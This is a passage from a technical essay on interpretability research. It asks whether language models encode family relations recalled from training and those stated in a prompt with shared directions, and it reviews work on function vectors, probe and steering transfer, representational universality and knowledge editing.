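Even perfect equivalence scores would not show that the model represents recalled and stated families in the same directions, because each comparison gets its own trained map. The model could arrange both families as perfect cones but use different directions in its residual stream for each. A later layer that reads ancestry from the directions for recalled families would then get no information about the stated one. Representations within a single model share the same axes, unlike those in two different models, so a stricter test can check whether the same directions represent the family in both cases.

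Baek and colleagues had the data for a more direct comparison. Their CKA table, for layers one third of the way through each model, includes a stated family whose tree has the same shape as the Kennedys'. But a score comparing that family with the recalled Kennedys would be hard to interpret. CKA gives high scores to noise, and the researcher must also decide which person in one family corresponds to which in the other. The shape of the tree doesn't determine how to match two childless siblings, and swapping them could change the score.

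### What a relation means to the model

A model could share three things between recalling kinship from training and reading it in the prompt: the meaning of a relation such as "mother", the arrangement of a family's members, and the steps from a question to its answer. The evidence for sharing is strongest for the meaning of relations, and much of it comes from function vectors.

If a prompt reads "new : old, short : long, rich :", a language model can continue with "poor". In 2023, Todd and colleagues traced this ability to about ten attention heads. They first recorded each head's average output on prompts whose pairs all showed the same relation. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the pairs no longer had a relation in common, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts. The effect of head $a$ is the resulting rise in the probability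 of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}(a) = P(y \mid \text{shuffled},\ a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled}).$$

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. When researchers compute this vector from examples in one prompt and add it to the model's activations on another prompt that contains only "rich", the model can recall the answer "poor".

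Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, extended this to 118 relations, including capitals, opposites, category membership, and cause and effect. They froze the weights of four models and adjusted only the function vectors, using as few as about 20 word pairs for some relations. Both small and large models completed word pairs better with the adjusted vectors than with the originals. The adjusted vectors also more closely matched human judgments of which relations are similar.

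They also combined the vectors to solve analogies whose relation was not among the 118. For "nose : scent :: antenna : ?", they measured how strongly each relation's vector made the model predict "scent" after "nose". A trained map turned these measurements into weights, and they added the weighted sum of the vectors to the model's activations at "antenna". They report that this markedly improved performance on difficult analogies. Without the added vectors, Llama-3.1-8B had the right word among its top five answers for 57.5 percent of one set of 40 analogies.

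The original function vectors are better evidence than the adjusted ones about whether recalled and stated kinship share a mechanism. The originals come from activations that the model produces by itself, whereas training could make an adjusted vector produce the right answer in a way the model doesn't normally use.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026) tested how much of the model's state this information takes up. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with example pairs from several factual relations, and corrupted versions with inconsistent pairs. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions from the intact prompt into the corrupted one restored 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, while copying the other 4,000 or so dimensions restored none. When the copied subspace came from a prompt about a different relation, the model's answers shifted towards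 that relation. Tang and colleagues caution that the whole mechanism may be larger than this subspace.

However, these prompts mostly contain pairs the model learned in training. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) separates tasks that require recall, such as naming a country's capital, from tasks that require understanding a text in the prompt, and notes that earlier research on function vectors focused on recall. The examples in a recall task show which relation to use, and the model recalls the fact from training, whereas a prompt that states who Eric's parent is supplies the fact itself.

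A researcher could compare recalled and stated kinship by computing a function vector for "mother" from famous people and their mothers, then adding it to a prompt that describes an invented family and ends with a daughter's name. If the model answered with the mother stated in the prompt, the same vector would work for recalling a relation from training and for reading one from the prompt.

### Ordinary kin words and nonsense words

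Pashby compared ordinary and nonsense kin words in problems about families described in the prompt, measuring only the models' answers. All four models did worse with the nonsense words, and they rarely solved a problem only in nonsense words. For example, Gemma 4 26B solved 135 of the 500 problems only in ordinary words and 2 only in nonsense words.

The losses also depended heavily on which relation the model had to name. The table gives the loss in percentage points, and a negative number means the model did better with nonsense words.

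| Correct answer | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandchild | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Aunt, uncle, niece, nephew or cousin | 41.7 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| Great-aunt or great-uncle | −4.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Relative by marriage | 50.5 | 32.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| All | 35.6 | 26.6 | 12.0 | 5.4 |

The loss for Qwen3.8-Max comes almost entirely from great-aunts and great-uncles, and without them it is 1.4 points. Qwen3.8-27B could hardly solve those problems even in ordinary words, so its negative figure doesn't reflect success with nonsense words.

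In one example, Adam is married to Kevin, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. All four models correctly answered "son-in-law" when the problem used ordinary words, but all four were wrong when it used nonsense words. Three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

In a follow-up on graphs with added distractors, Pashby changed how two of the models had to answer. When the prompt listed the 15 permitted kin words, the loss for Gemma 4 31B fell from 35.6 points to 4.0. It fell to 0.4 when the model answered with a letter that stood for a kin word. With the list, Qwen3.8-27B went from a loss of 11.6 points to a gain of 9.8. Both models could therefore combine links stated in nonsense words, and much of their difficulty may lie in turning those links into an English kin word. But the list also adds familiar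 kin words to the prompt, which might help the model interpret the nonsense words.

Pashby claims only that the models' success depends on how the prompt presents the relations. A model could make its errors while translating the nonsense words into ordinary ones, and then combine the links in the same way for both versions. Ruling this out would require looking at the model's internal states. Pashby also told the models not to translate, but they translated anyway.

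These results support the view that models reading about a new family draw on what they learned in training about words like "parent". The evidence for kinship is indirect, because Pashby didn't examine activations and the experiments that did mainly used other relations.

### How the model arranges the family

Recalled and stated kinship can share a meaning for "parent" without sharing an arrangement of parents and children. The closest comparison of a recalled arrangement with a stated one uses the days of the week. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, such as one beginning with Wednesday and Monday. They then recorded the vector at the last token of several differently worded prompts about each day and averaged the vectors for that day.

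To compare these vectors with an order, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA). This ranks all pairs of days by how far apart their vectors are, then correlates that ranking with the distances around a ring:

$$T_{ij} = \min(|i-j|,\ N-|i-j|),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are two days' places in the order and $N$ is 7. In Gemma 4 31B, the correlation averaged 0.87 for the scrambled order and −0.03 for the usual one. The stated order had replaced the recalled one almost completely, even though both involve the same seven words.

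The vectors still followed the usual order at the word for the day, but by the end of the sentence the scrambled order dominated. This may help explain why Park and colleagues, who recorded activations at the day words, found the usual ring still dominant in their experiment with scrambled days. Their prompts also conveyed the order through a random walk instead of stating it. For families, comparing vectors at a person's name could likewise give a different result from comparing them at the end of the question. Model size matters too, because Qwen3.5-9B kept the usual ring and Llama-3.1-8B did not form the scrambled one.

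David and Fomin also described trees of parents and children using arbitrary tokens. In Gemma 4 31B, distances between the vectors correlated with depth in the tree, at 0.92 for small trees and 0.73 for trees of depth four. Tokens at the same depth lay close together, and parents and children were the farthest apart. Simple blending of neighbours would pull parents and children together, so it can't be the main explanation. But David and Fomin don't claim that the vectors embed the tree faithfully, and a model could arrange people by generation without representing who descends from whom.

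They also replaced one day's activation with another's, and the large models answered with the other day's successor in the scrambled order, so the activation affects the answer. But the same would happen if the activation only identified the day being asked about and the model then looked up the next day in the prompt. David and Fomin leave open whether the model builds the new arrangement from nothing or adapts a stored one.

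Studies suggest that models store a family learned in training differently from one described in the prompt. In the networks Ravfogel and colleagues studied, a person's vector contained codes for that person's relatives. Qin and colleagues found that models reading about a family instead bound each name to a position in a structure that did not itself contain names.

Some of this difference may reflect where the information is available. A question about a recalled person may contain only one relevant name, so the model has to assemble what it knows at that name or at later tokens. A description in the prompt gives every relative their own tokens, so the model can leave the information spread across them until it reaches the question. The two cases could therefore still share a representation of the family's structure, but the evidence doesn't establish that they do.

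### How the model gets to an answer

Recalled and stated kinship differ most clearly in retrieval. Models often fail to reverse a fact that they recall but can usually reverse one stated in the prompt. They can also use the order in which a prompt lists facts. Recalled facts have no such order, because models learn them from thousands of documents.

Zhou shows that when the model uses this order, its state needs to contain little more than a fact's position. In one experiment, Zhou took the model's state after a question about one list and used it to replace the state after a question about a second list. Suppose the first question was about the third fact in the first list, and the second question was about the first fact in the second list. If the copied state contained the third fact itself, the model should give the answer from the first list. If it contained only the fact's position,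 the model should give the third answer from the second list. Qwen2.5-7B did the latter in 80.9 percent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 72.0 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 51.3 percent. A state containing only a position in a list would not help a model find Caroline Kennedy's father in its weights.

This difference fades in later layers, where the state contains the answer. In Gemma, copying the state at block 23 made the model begin with the first word of the other list's answer in 67.0 percent of cases. One answer, "baked apple crumble", joined the first word from one list to the dish from the other. Recalled and stated relatives might therefore look alike near the output only because the model is about to write a name in both cases.

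Jang and colleagues restored failed recall of a capital using a vector from a prompt about a different fact, so recall has its own general retrieval signal. At layer 4 of Pythia-410M, even a vector from a prompt that named no country raised accuracy to 0.734, so much of the effect there came from the form of the request. By layer 6, accuracy with such a vector was only 0.02, compared with 0.70 to 0.78 for vectors from prompts that named a country or other entity. Unlike Zhou's vectors, which select one fact from a list, these make facts accessible without selecting a particular one.

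A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it from some prompts. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained small two-layer transformers on facts about 256 invented subjects with eight attributes each. The training text resembled short encyclopedia entries, in which the words between a subject and its attribute indicated the kind of attribute. The models recalled the facts well in that format, but their accuracy was close to zero when a prompt listed only subject-attribute pairs, in the style of "Niagara Falls, Canada; Colosseum, Italy; Parthenon".

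Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on lists of pairs that covered half of the subjects, and the models could answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning hadn't taught them any facts about the other half, so it must have given them a new way to reach facts they already stored. Fine-tuning worked equally well when its data had one to five filler words between each subject and its attribute, which made the format slightly different from the test. As the models learned this, low-dimensional codes for the kind of attribute appeared in their activations, much like the subspace in Llama-3-8B.

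A model that retrieves recalled and stated families by different routes doesn't necessarily store them differently. Recall itself can use several routes, as Elhelo and colleagues found when models learned a fact in one question format and could not use it in another. Researchers comparing recalled and stated families should therefore ask about both in the same format.

### Training a probe on one and testing it on the other

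A direct test, without the toy networks, would be to train a probe on families stated in prompts and apply it unchanged to families the model recalls, then do the reverse.

Invented families are better than real ones for comparing recalled and stated kinship, because real families' names contain clues and the model may already have learned about those families in training. A researcher could give every invented person a unique full name, with first names and surnames assigned at random, and fine-tune one copy of a model on half of the families until it recalls them. The other half would appear only in prompts. The researcher would swap the halves for a second copy, so that every family is recalled by one copy and stated in the prompt to the other. Any clue left in the names would then be present in both conditions.

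The prompts also need to match. A prompt about a recalled family should include a description of some unrelated family, so that it is as long as a prompt about a stated one. The statements should come in random order so that the probe can't rely on order of mention. The researcher would ask the same question in both conditions. They would record the activation at the name of the first person and at the end of the question, from layers before those where the state contains the answer.

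The two kinds of prompt may still shift all activations by some constant vector $c$, which could defeat a probe even if the family's arrangement is the same. A probe that uses only differences between people avoids this, because for any linear map $W$,

$$W(h_i + c) - W(h_j + c) = Wh_i - Wh_j.$$

The cone decoder and a probe for the distance between two people in the tree both have this property. In *H-Probes*, a distance probe transferred substantially to trees deeper than those it was trained on. *H-Probes* suggests that distance transfers more easily than depth because measuring depth requires a stable reference to the root, while distance can be computed from the relative positions of two points.

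Let $A_{S \to R}$ be the accuracy on recalled families of a probe trained on stated ones, let $A_{R \to R}$ be the accuracy of a probe trained and tested on different recalled families, and let $A_0$ be the accuracy after shuffling people among positions in the tree. A simple measure of transfer is

$$\frac{A_{S \to R} - A_0}{A_{R \to R} - A_0}.$$

If a probe is 90 percent accurate on the kind of kinship it was trained on and 70 percent accurate on the other kind, and chance is 50 percent, it keeps half of its advantage over chance. The results can be interpreted only if each probe works on new families of its own kind.

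| Stated to recalled | Recalled to stated | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The same directions represent both kinds of family |
| Works | Fails | The probe trained on recalled families relies on something that stated families lack |
| Fails | Works | The probe trained on stated families relies on something in the prompt, such as which names occur together |
| Fails | Fails | The model uses different directions, even if both families form a cone |

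An equivalence score can't distinguish the first row from the last. If the probe works both ways, patching could test whether the model uses the shared directions. A researcher would copy a stated person's coordinates into a recalled person's activation and check whether the answers about ancestry change as predicted.

A failure would mean little if the model were too small to reliably answer questions about the families stated in the prompt. Fine-tuning might also store invented families differently from families learned in ordinary training, so the test would be worth repeating on the Kennedys, even though their names are harder to control.

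Nobody appears to have published this test since 2025, though an older or unpublished version may exist. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on recalled kinship only, using families left out when they fitted their probes. A researcher could start with their models and invented families and would only need to add new families in the prompt.

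## What universality would give interpretability research

A probe that worked on both recalled and stated families would save researchers from training a separate one for each. Universality across models would save more work, because researchers usually have to train new probes and trace new mechanisms for every model they study. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) argues that if circuits differ completely from model to model, working out their details by hand makes little sense, and researchers should put more effort into automated methods.

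Universality became prominent in interpretability through *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues. They proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained for different tasks. A feature is a property that a network detects, and a circuit is a group of connected units that computes something from features. Their examples came from image networks, several of which had units that responded to curves.

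Baek and colleagues used the word "universality" for something else, the arrangement of a family's vectors. Applied to kinship, the word can mean at least four things:

| Claim | For a family | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Both models' activations contain each person's generation | A probe trained separately on each model works on new people |
| Shared geometry | One linear map takes each person's vector in one model to their vector in the other | The map works for people left out of its training |
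| Shared procedure | Both models find a grandmother by first finding the mother | The same edits change both models' answers in the same way |
| Shared components | The same kind of attention head fetches the mother's name in both | Disabling those heads has the same effect in both |

If two models represent a family with the same geometry, the map that matches their vectors also transfers a linear probe from one model to the other, so both contain the information the probe reads. They could still use different procedures. For example, one might compute ancestry from that geometry while the other follows stored links.

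The mosaic experiments of Qin and colleagues are the best kinship evidence for a shared procedure, because the same edits had similar effects in every model that could do the task. Shared components are harder to find, at least among single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across GPT-2 models trained from different random starts. Induction heads, the copying heads that helped to explain the word grids, are a better example of a shared component, because researchers have found them in many transformers.

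### The platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known later form of the idea concerns geometry. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real objects on a cave wall. In this analogy, text and images correspond to the shadows.

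*Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) explains that two models converge if their kernels, the tables of dot products that CKA compares, become more alike. Identical kernels would be a strong form of shared geometry, because two sets of vectors have the same dot products only if a rotation or reflection turns one set into the other, without the stretching that a general linear map allows.

Huh and colleagues found that image models which did well on a range of tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. Language models that predicted text better tended to have representations closer to those of image models. In one comparison, the smallest BLOOM model scored lowest on both measures and the 65-billion-weight Llama scored highest.

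Gröger and colleagues weakened this evidence. After they corrected the scores for chance, only agreement about nearest neighbours still grew with model size. They call the surviving claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis and present it as a refinement, since models that converged on the same overall geometry would also agree about neighbours. They say the main open question is why models would agree about neighbours but not about the overall geometry. In *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where part of the work took place, Brbić describes the original authors' response as "very constructive".

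*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the disagreement by ordering the criteria for similarity in a lattice. The platonic hypothesis is that there is agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it is overlap between neighbours, a criterion near the bottom.

Most practical uses of universality require more than two models having the same nearest neighbours for each person. Caroline Kennedy's nearest neighbours might be her brother and her cousins in both models, yet the models might place her grandfather in directions that no single map could match. An ancestry probe trained on one model would then fail on the other.

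There is better evidence that language models are similar overall. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) compared 23 language models from five families, using a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word and layer, the method finds the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. The study compared these directions for 1,456 words. In late layers, the similarity between models from different families, measured by CKA corrected for chance, averaged 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the words.

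Part of that score comes from the models' last step, where fixed vectors convert the final activation into word probabilities. When Murphy and Brostow kept those vectors but replaced the layers before them with random ones, CKA was still 0.57. Training the layers therefore accounts for about 0.21 of the score.

These results are consistent with those of Gröger and colleagues. Two models can be similar without becoming more similar as they get larger, and Murphy and Brostow found that similarity within model families stopped increasing at about one billion weights. Gröger and colleagues also compared language models with image models, which are less similar to begin with.

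### Why models might converge, and why they might not

Yao and Feucht summarize three reasons Huh and colleagues give for expecting representations to converge. Fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so training on many tasks should narrow the options. Larger models are more likely to reach a shared solution. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and more strongly as they get bigger.

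The toy networks illustrate the first reason, since only those trained on all 18 relations had to represent gender. But the claim about size seems to conflict with Baek and colleagues' starvation hypothesis, unless, as they suggest, a large model's many tasks use up its extra capacity.

Shared training data is a simpler explanation for similar representations. Developers train most large models on overlapping collections of web text, so two models may represent the Kennedys similarly because they learned from the same articles. The models might differ more when few documents mention a family, or when one model learned mostly from a language that groups relatives differently.

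The theory of learning dynamics in *When Representations Align* only partly supports universality. In its experiments, flexible networks widely shared certain behaviours, but many others depended quantitatively on the architecture. Networks that learn in similar ways may also end up representing a particular family differently.

The training objective itself leaves a good deal open. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, one layer could apply any invertible matrix $M$ to its output and the next could undo it. As Murphy and Brostow point out, normalization removes much of this freedom. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before a layer reads it:

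$$n(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If $M$ stretches some directions more than others, the rescaling depends on which way $h$ points, and no fixed linear map can undo the effect for every $h$. Only a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform change of scale leaves the model's function intact.

This fixes the angles within each model but doesn't make them the same across two models. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the normalization in a small image model, a rotation still recovered as large a share of the best linear map's effect as before. They leave the rest of the explanation as a conjecture.

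Research on kinship also provides a direct counterexample to convergence. Some of the transformers Kim and colleagues trained could reverse family facts, while others that differed only in their random initialization could not.

### Moving a probe between models

If two models share their geometry, a researcher could train a probe for "ancestor" on one and use it on the other. Suppose a map fitted on ordinary text approximates model A's activations from model B's:

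$$h_A \approx M_{B \to A}\,h_B + b.$$

A probe $w$ on model A produces the score $w^\top h_A$. Substituting gives

$$w^\top h_A \approx (M_{B \to A}^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top b,$$

so the corresponding probe on B is $M_{B \to A}^\top w$. A steering vector $\delta$ has to go through the map in the opposite direction, as $M_{A \to B}\,\delta$. The shift drops out because $\delta$ is a difference between activations.

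Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both kinds of transfer on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They moved directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment between every pair of models, which gave 12 comparisons. They fitted the maps without using the texts that defined these concepts.

The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probes had. Transferred steering vectors had 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The gap is less certain than it appears from these figures, because the receiving models' own probes were nearly perfect, which compresses differences between probes at the top of the scale. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65 to 79 percent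 and did better than steering in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Under Sadeghi and Becker's preset criteria, 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive.

Even within one model, the best direction for reading a feature can be the wrong direction for steering it. Suppose the first coordinate of a person's vector is their generation plus a number for how old-fashioned their name is, and the second is only the number for the name. The best probe for generation subtracts the second coordinate from the first. Moving someone to another generation should change only the first coordinate, but adding the probe's direction $(1, -1)$ to the vector also changes the second.

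Sadeghi and Becker studied a continuous range of directions between these two,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the property, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the name coordinate has variance $\sigma^2$, this formula gives a direction proportional to $(\sigma^2 + \lambda,\, -\sigma^2)$. It approaches $(1, -1)$ when $\lambda$ is small and $(1, 0)$ when $\lambda$ is large.

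In every main comparison, steering worked best at a larger $\lambda$ than probing did. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction changed the model's answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as $\Delta\mu$ did when both disturbed unrelated text equally. A probe that finds ancestry in a second model would therefore be evidence of shared information, and probably of shared geometry, but it wouldn't show that the second model uses that direction to determine who is whose ancestor.

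### Moving words, languages and images

Murphy and Brostow tested how much of the match between models is a pure rotation. They fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the directions for 300 others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of each transferred direction with those of the receiving model's own direction for the same word. At middle depth, the correlation was 0.78 for a rotation, 92 percent of the 0.85 for the best linear map. A rotation fitted on mismatched words gave no positive correlation.

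This supports a shared geometry of word meanings, which would include words like "mother" and "niece". It doesn't show whether two models encode the same person as John F. Kennedy's mother, since that fact isn't part of any single word's direction.

Transfer between text and images was much weaker. Murphy and Brostow moved directions between language models and image classifiers trained without text. All 437 pairs of models showed a positive effect both from text to images and from images to text, but the transferred directions had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. About two-thirds of the rise in a class's score also went to closely related classes. For kinship, the equivalent would be an "aunt" direction that mostly raised the scores of all words for female relatives.

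*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* found a sharper split between languages when it moved steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Each vector was meant to make the model answer in a particular European language. The transferred vectors worked nearly as well as the larger model's own vectors for some languages and hardly at all for others, with few in between. An average over languages would have hidden this, so a test on family relations should report each relation separately. A map that works for "mother" could fail for "sister-in-law".

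Researchers can avoid transfer by learning a common set of features from the start. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one sparse autoencoder to take activations from any of several image models and reconstruct those of the others. It learned shared features ranging from colours to whole objects. But training rewards the autoencoder for finding what the models have in common, so the existence of shared features doesn't by itself measure how alike the models are.

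### Small models as guides to large ones

Small models take less compute to study, and researchers can train them on data they control. A tool such as a steering vector transfers from a small model to a large one only if their representations share a geometry, while an explanation such as "the model follows one link at a time" transfers only if both models use the same procedure.

Some evidence suggests that tools transfer between models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted linear maps between the vectors that different models use to score output words. When steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights were moved through these maps to the 8-billion-weight model, their effects mostly followed the same trends as those of that model's own steering vectors. However, Meta derived the two smaller models partly from larger Llama models,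 so the models are not independent. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) used the same method, with a map fitted on 100,000 tokens, to move a probe vector from a model trained on one task to a general reasoning model with 14 billion weights.

Explanations are riskier to transfer between models. Someone who had studied only the smaller Qwen model in David and Fomin's experiment with scrambled days would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the larger Gemma model. And many of the smaller models that Qin and colleagues tested could not reliably infer unstated relations, so those models had no successful procedure to study.

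The same problem arises between open models and frontier systems. The largest model Murphy and Brostow tested has 32 billion weights, and the largest Sadeghi and Becker tested has 12 billion. Outside researchers can't record the activations of closed models, so they can't check whether the same maps would work there. Frontier systems also often write out their reasoning before they answer. A system that writes "Beth is Carol's mother" before naming the grandmother has turned part of its answer into a stated relation, so a single activation at Carol's name may explain little of what follows. Methods can transfer more easily than findings. Gurnee and colleagues first used the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's closed Claude models, and Murphy and Brostow then applied it to open ones.

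### Invented families as substitutes for remembered ones

Invented families described in a prompt can stand in for the Kennedys, whom a model recalls from training, only if universality holds within that model, so that it treats the two cases alike. Applying a probe trained on one case to the other is justified if the model represents relations with the same geometry in both. Extending conclusions about how the model answers also requires it to use the same procedure in both.

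An experiment on cities shows why this can't be assumed. Yao and Feucht describe work by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models to predict distances between known cities and unknown ones with labels such as "City 19134". They then asked what people commonly eat in City 19134, without giving any distances in the prompt. To answer, a model had to have worked out in training which city the label stood for. In a related multiple-choice test on mathematical functions, GPT-3.5 chose the correct function for a symbol 74 percent of the time.

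Across the tasks, models did better when they had learned the evidence in fine-tuning than when the same kind of evidence was in the prompt. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where facts in the prompt are easier to use. Facts in the prompt are therefore not always easier to use than facts from training, and a model that fails to combine facts about an invented family in the prompt may still be able to combine facts about a family it learned.

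This experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show whether the two kinds of evidence led to the same vectors. Researchers could run an equivalent for kinship by fine-tuning a model on the relatives of "Person 19134", a label for Caroline Kennedy, and then comparing the label's vector with the vector at her name. A match would suggest that a family learned in fine-tuning can stand in for one learned in ordinary training.

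### Editing a relation and its consequences

An edit to one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. This requires the model to compute its answers about all of these facts from a shared representation. Universality would add only that the same editing method works on other models. Kim and colleagues trained models on the same facts, and edits spread to related facts in only some of them, so a method developed on one model could fail on another of the same design.

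Some consequences also depend on time. Jacqueline Kennedy's husband was John F. Kennedy in 1960 and Aristotle Onassis in 1970. An edit that overwrote the first answer with the second would make the model wrong about 1960.

*PRISM Edit* (2026) addressed this problem for facts in general. It optimized one vector so that the model would give a new answer to prompts with a recent date, the old answer to prompts with an earlier date, and a suitable answer to prompts with no date. In a test on 100 records, it placed the vector directly at the subject's name in layer 8 of an edited LLaMA-3-8B. A control vector optimized only for the new answer succeeded on prompts with a recent date or no date but failed almost completely on those with an earlier date.

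The control shows that inserting a new answer isn't enough to preserve the old one. Success on the earlier dates alone is weaker evidence, because the model often gave the old answer without any inserted vector, and even with a random one. Success in all three contexts with the same vector is more useful because it suggests that one vector at a name can support different answers depending on the question, as the stacked codes of Ravfogel and colleagues did for different relations. The experiment doesn't show that other models would use the vector in the same way.

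### When the map does the work

A successful transfer can reflect the map more than the models. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) gives an example in its formula for moving a steering vector $v$ from a small model to a large one:

$$\tilde{v} = Av + p.$$

The shift $p$ would be right for an activation, but a steering vector is a difference between activations. If $v$ is zero, meaning the small model contributes nothing, the formula still pushes the large model by $p$, which might help or hurt. A control with $v$ set to zero would measure the effect of this push, and leaving out $p$, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would avoid it.

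The map can also fit poorly on text about the concept being transferred. Sadeghi and Becker attribute part of the loss in steering to their maps because the maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variation in activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A kinship direction could fail to transfer for the same reason, especially if few of the texts used to fit the map mentioned relatives.

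A good map between models may still transfer something simpler than what a language model has learned, such as which words occur together. Murphy and Brostow moved word directions into a model that answers questions about images, so that it reported an elephant in a photograph of a dog. Rotated directions from language models worked 87 percent of the time, while GloVe vectors, which only record how words occur together in text, worked 51 percent of the time. GloVe vectors have 300 dimensions, and language model directions restricted to 300 dimensions worked 74 percent of the time, so the fair comparison is 74 percent with 51 percent. Kinship words also occur together, so a study of their geometry would need the same GloVe control.

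*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that a probe's success shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and that a flexible enough probe can produce a positive result by itself. Linear probes meet the first condition, because after any invertible linear change of coordinates, another linear probe gives the same scores. The results of a probe that compares distances can change unless the new coordinates are a rotation or uniform rescaling of the old ones.

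### How the genealogy authors changed their conclusion

In the abstract of their 2024 paper, Baek and colleagues claimed "hints of universality, where equivalent representations are learned" in toy networks, in prompts and in training. They hoped that understanding such representations better would help researchers correct errors, remove dangerous information and detect deception.

The abstract of *Investigating Representation Universality* is more cautious, describing the cone probe and the stitching experiments as evidence that "might support" universality. It does not claim that recalled and stated families have equivalent representations. Its main conclusion is that graphs lack ground-truth representations, the problem noted earlier. The institute's summary of the paper makes a stronger claim, that language models "appear to converge" on cone-shaped encodings, though it also calls the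 stitching results mixed.

Ground truth would mean knowing in advance which vectors a model should have for a given family. The family tree is known, but it determines only the right answers. A model could produce those answers with a cone, depths combined with distances, a separate link for each parent-child pair, or codes for relatives stored at each name. Several of these could be present in the same activations.

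This makes both positive and negative results hard to interpret. A cone probe may fail because the model represents the family well in another form, and if it succeeds, the cone may be only one way to read a representation that the model uses differently. Comparing two models doesn't settle this, because both could contain a readable cone but use something else to answer. Similarity scores in general lack the same standard, so Gröger and colleagues report whether there is calibrated evidence for convergence and don't claim to prove it.

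Researchers could supply some ground truth by hand-building three small transformers that give the same answers but store a family differently, one as a cone, another as separate links and the third as codes at each name. Running the cone probe, patching and stitching on these models would show which tests can distinguish the three. If a method finds a cone in all of them, finding one in Llama with that method wouldn't be good evidence that Llama has a cone.
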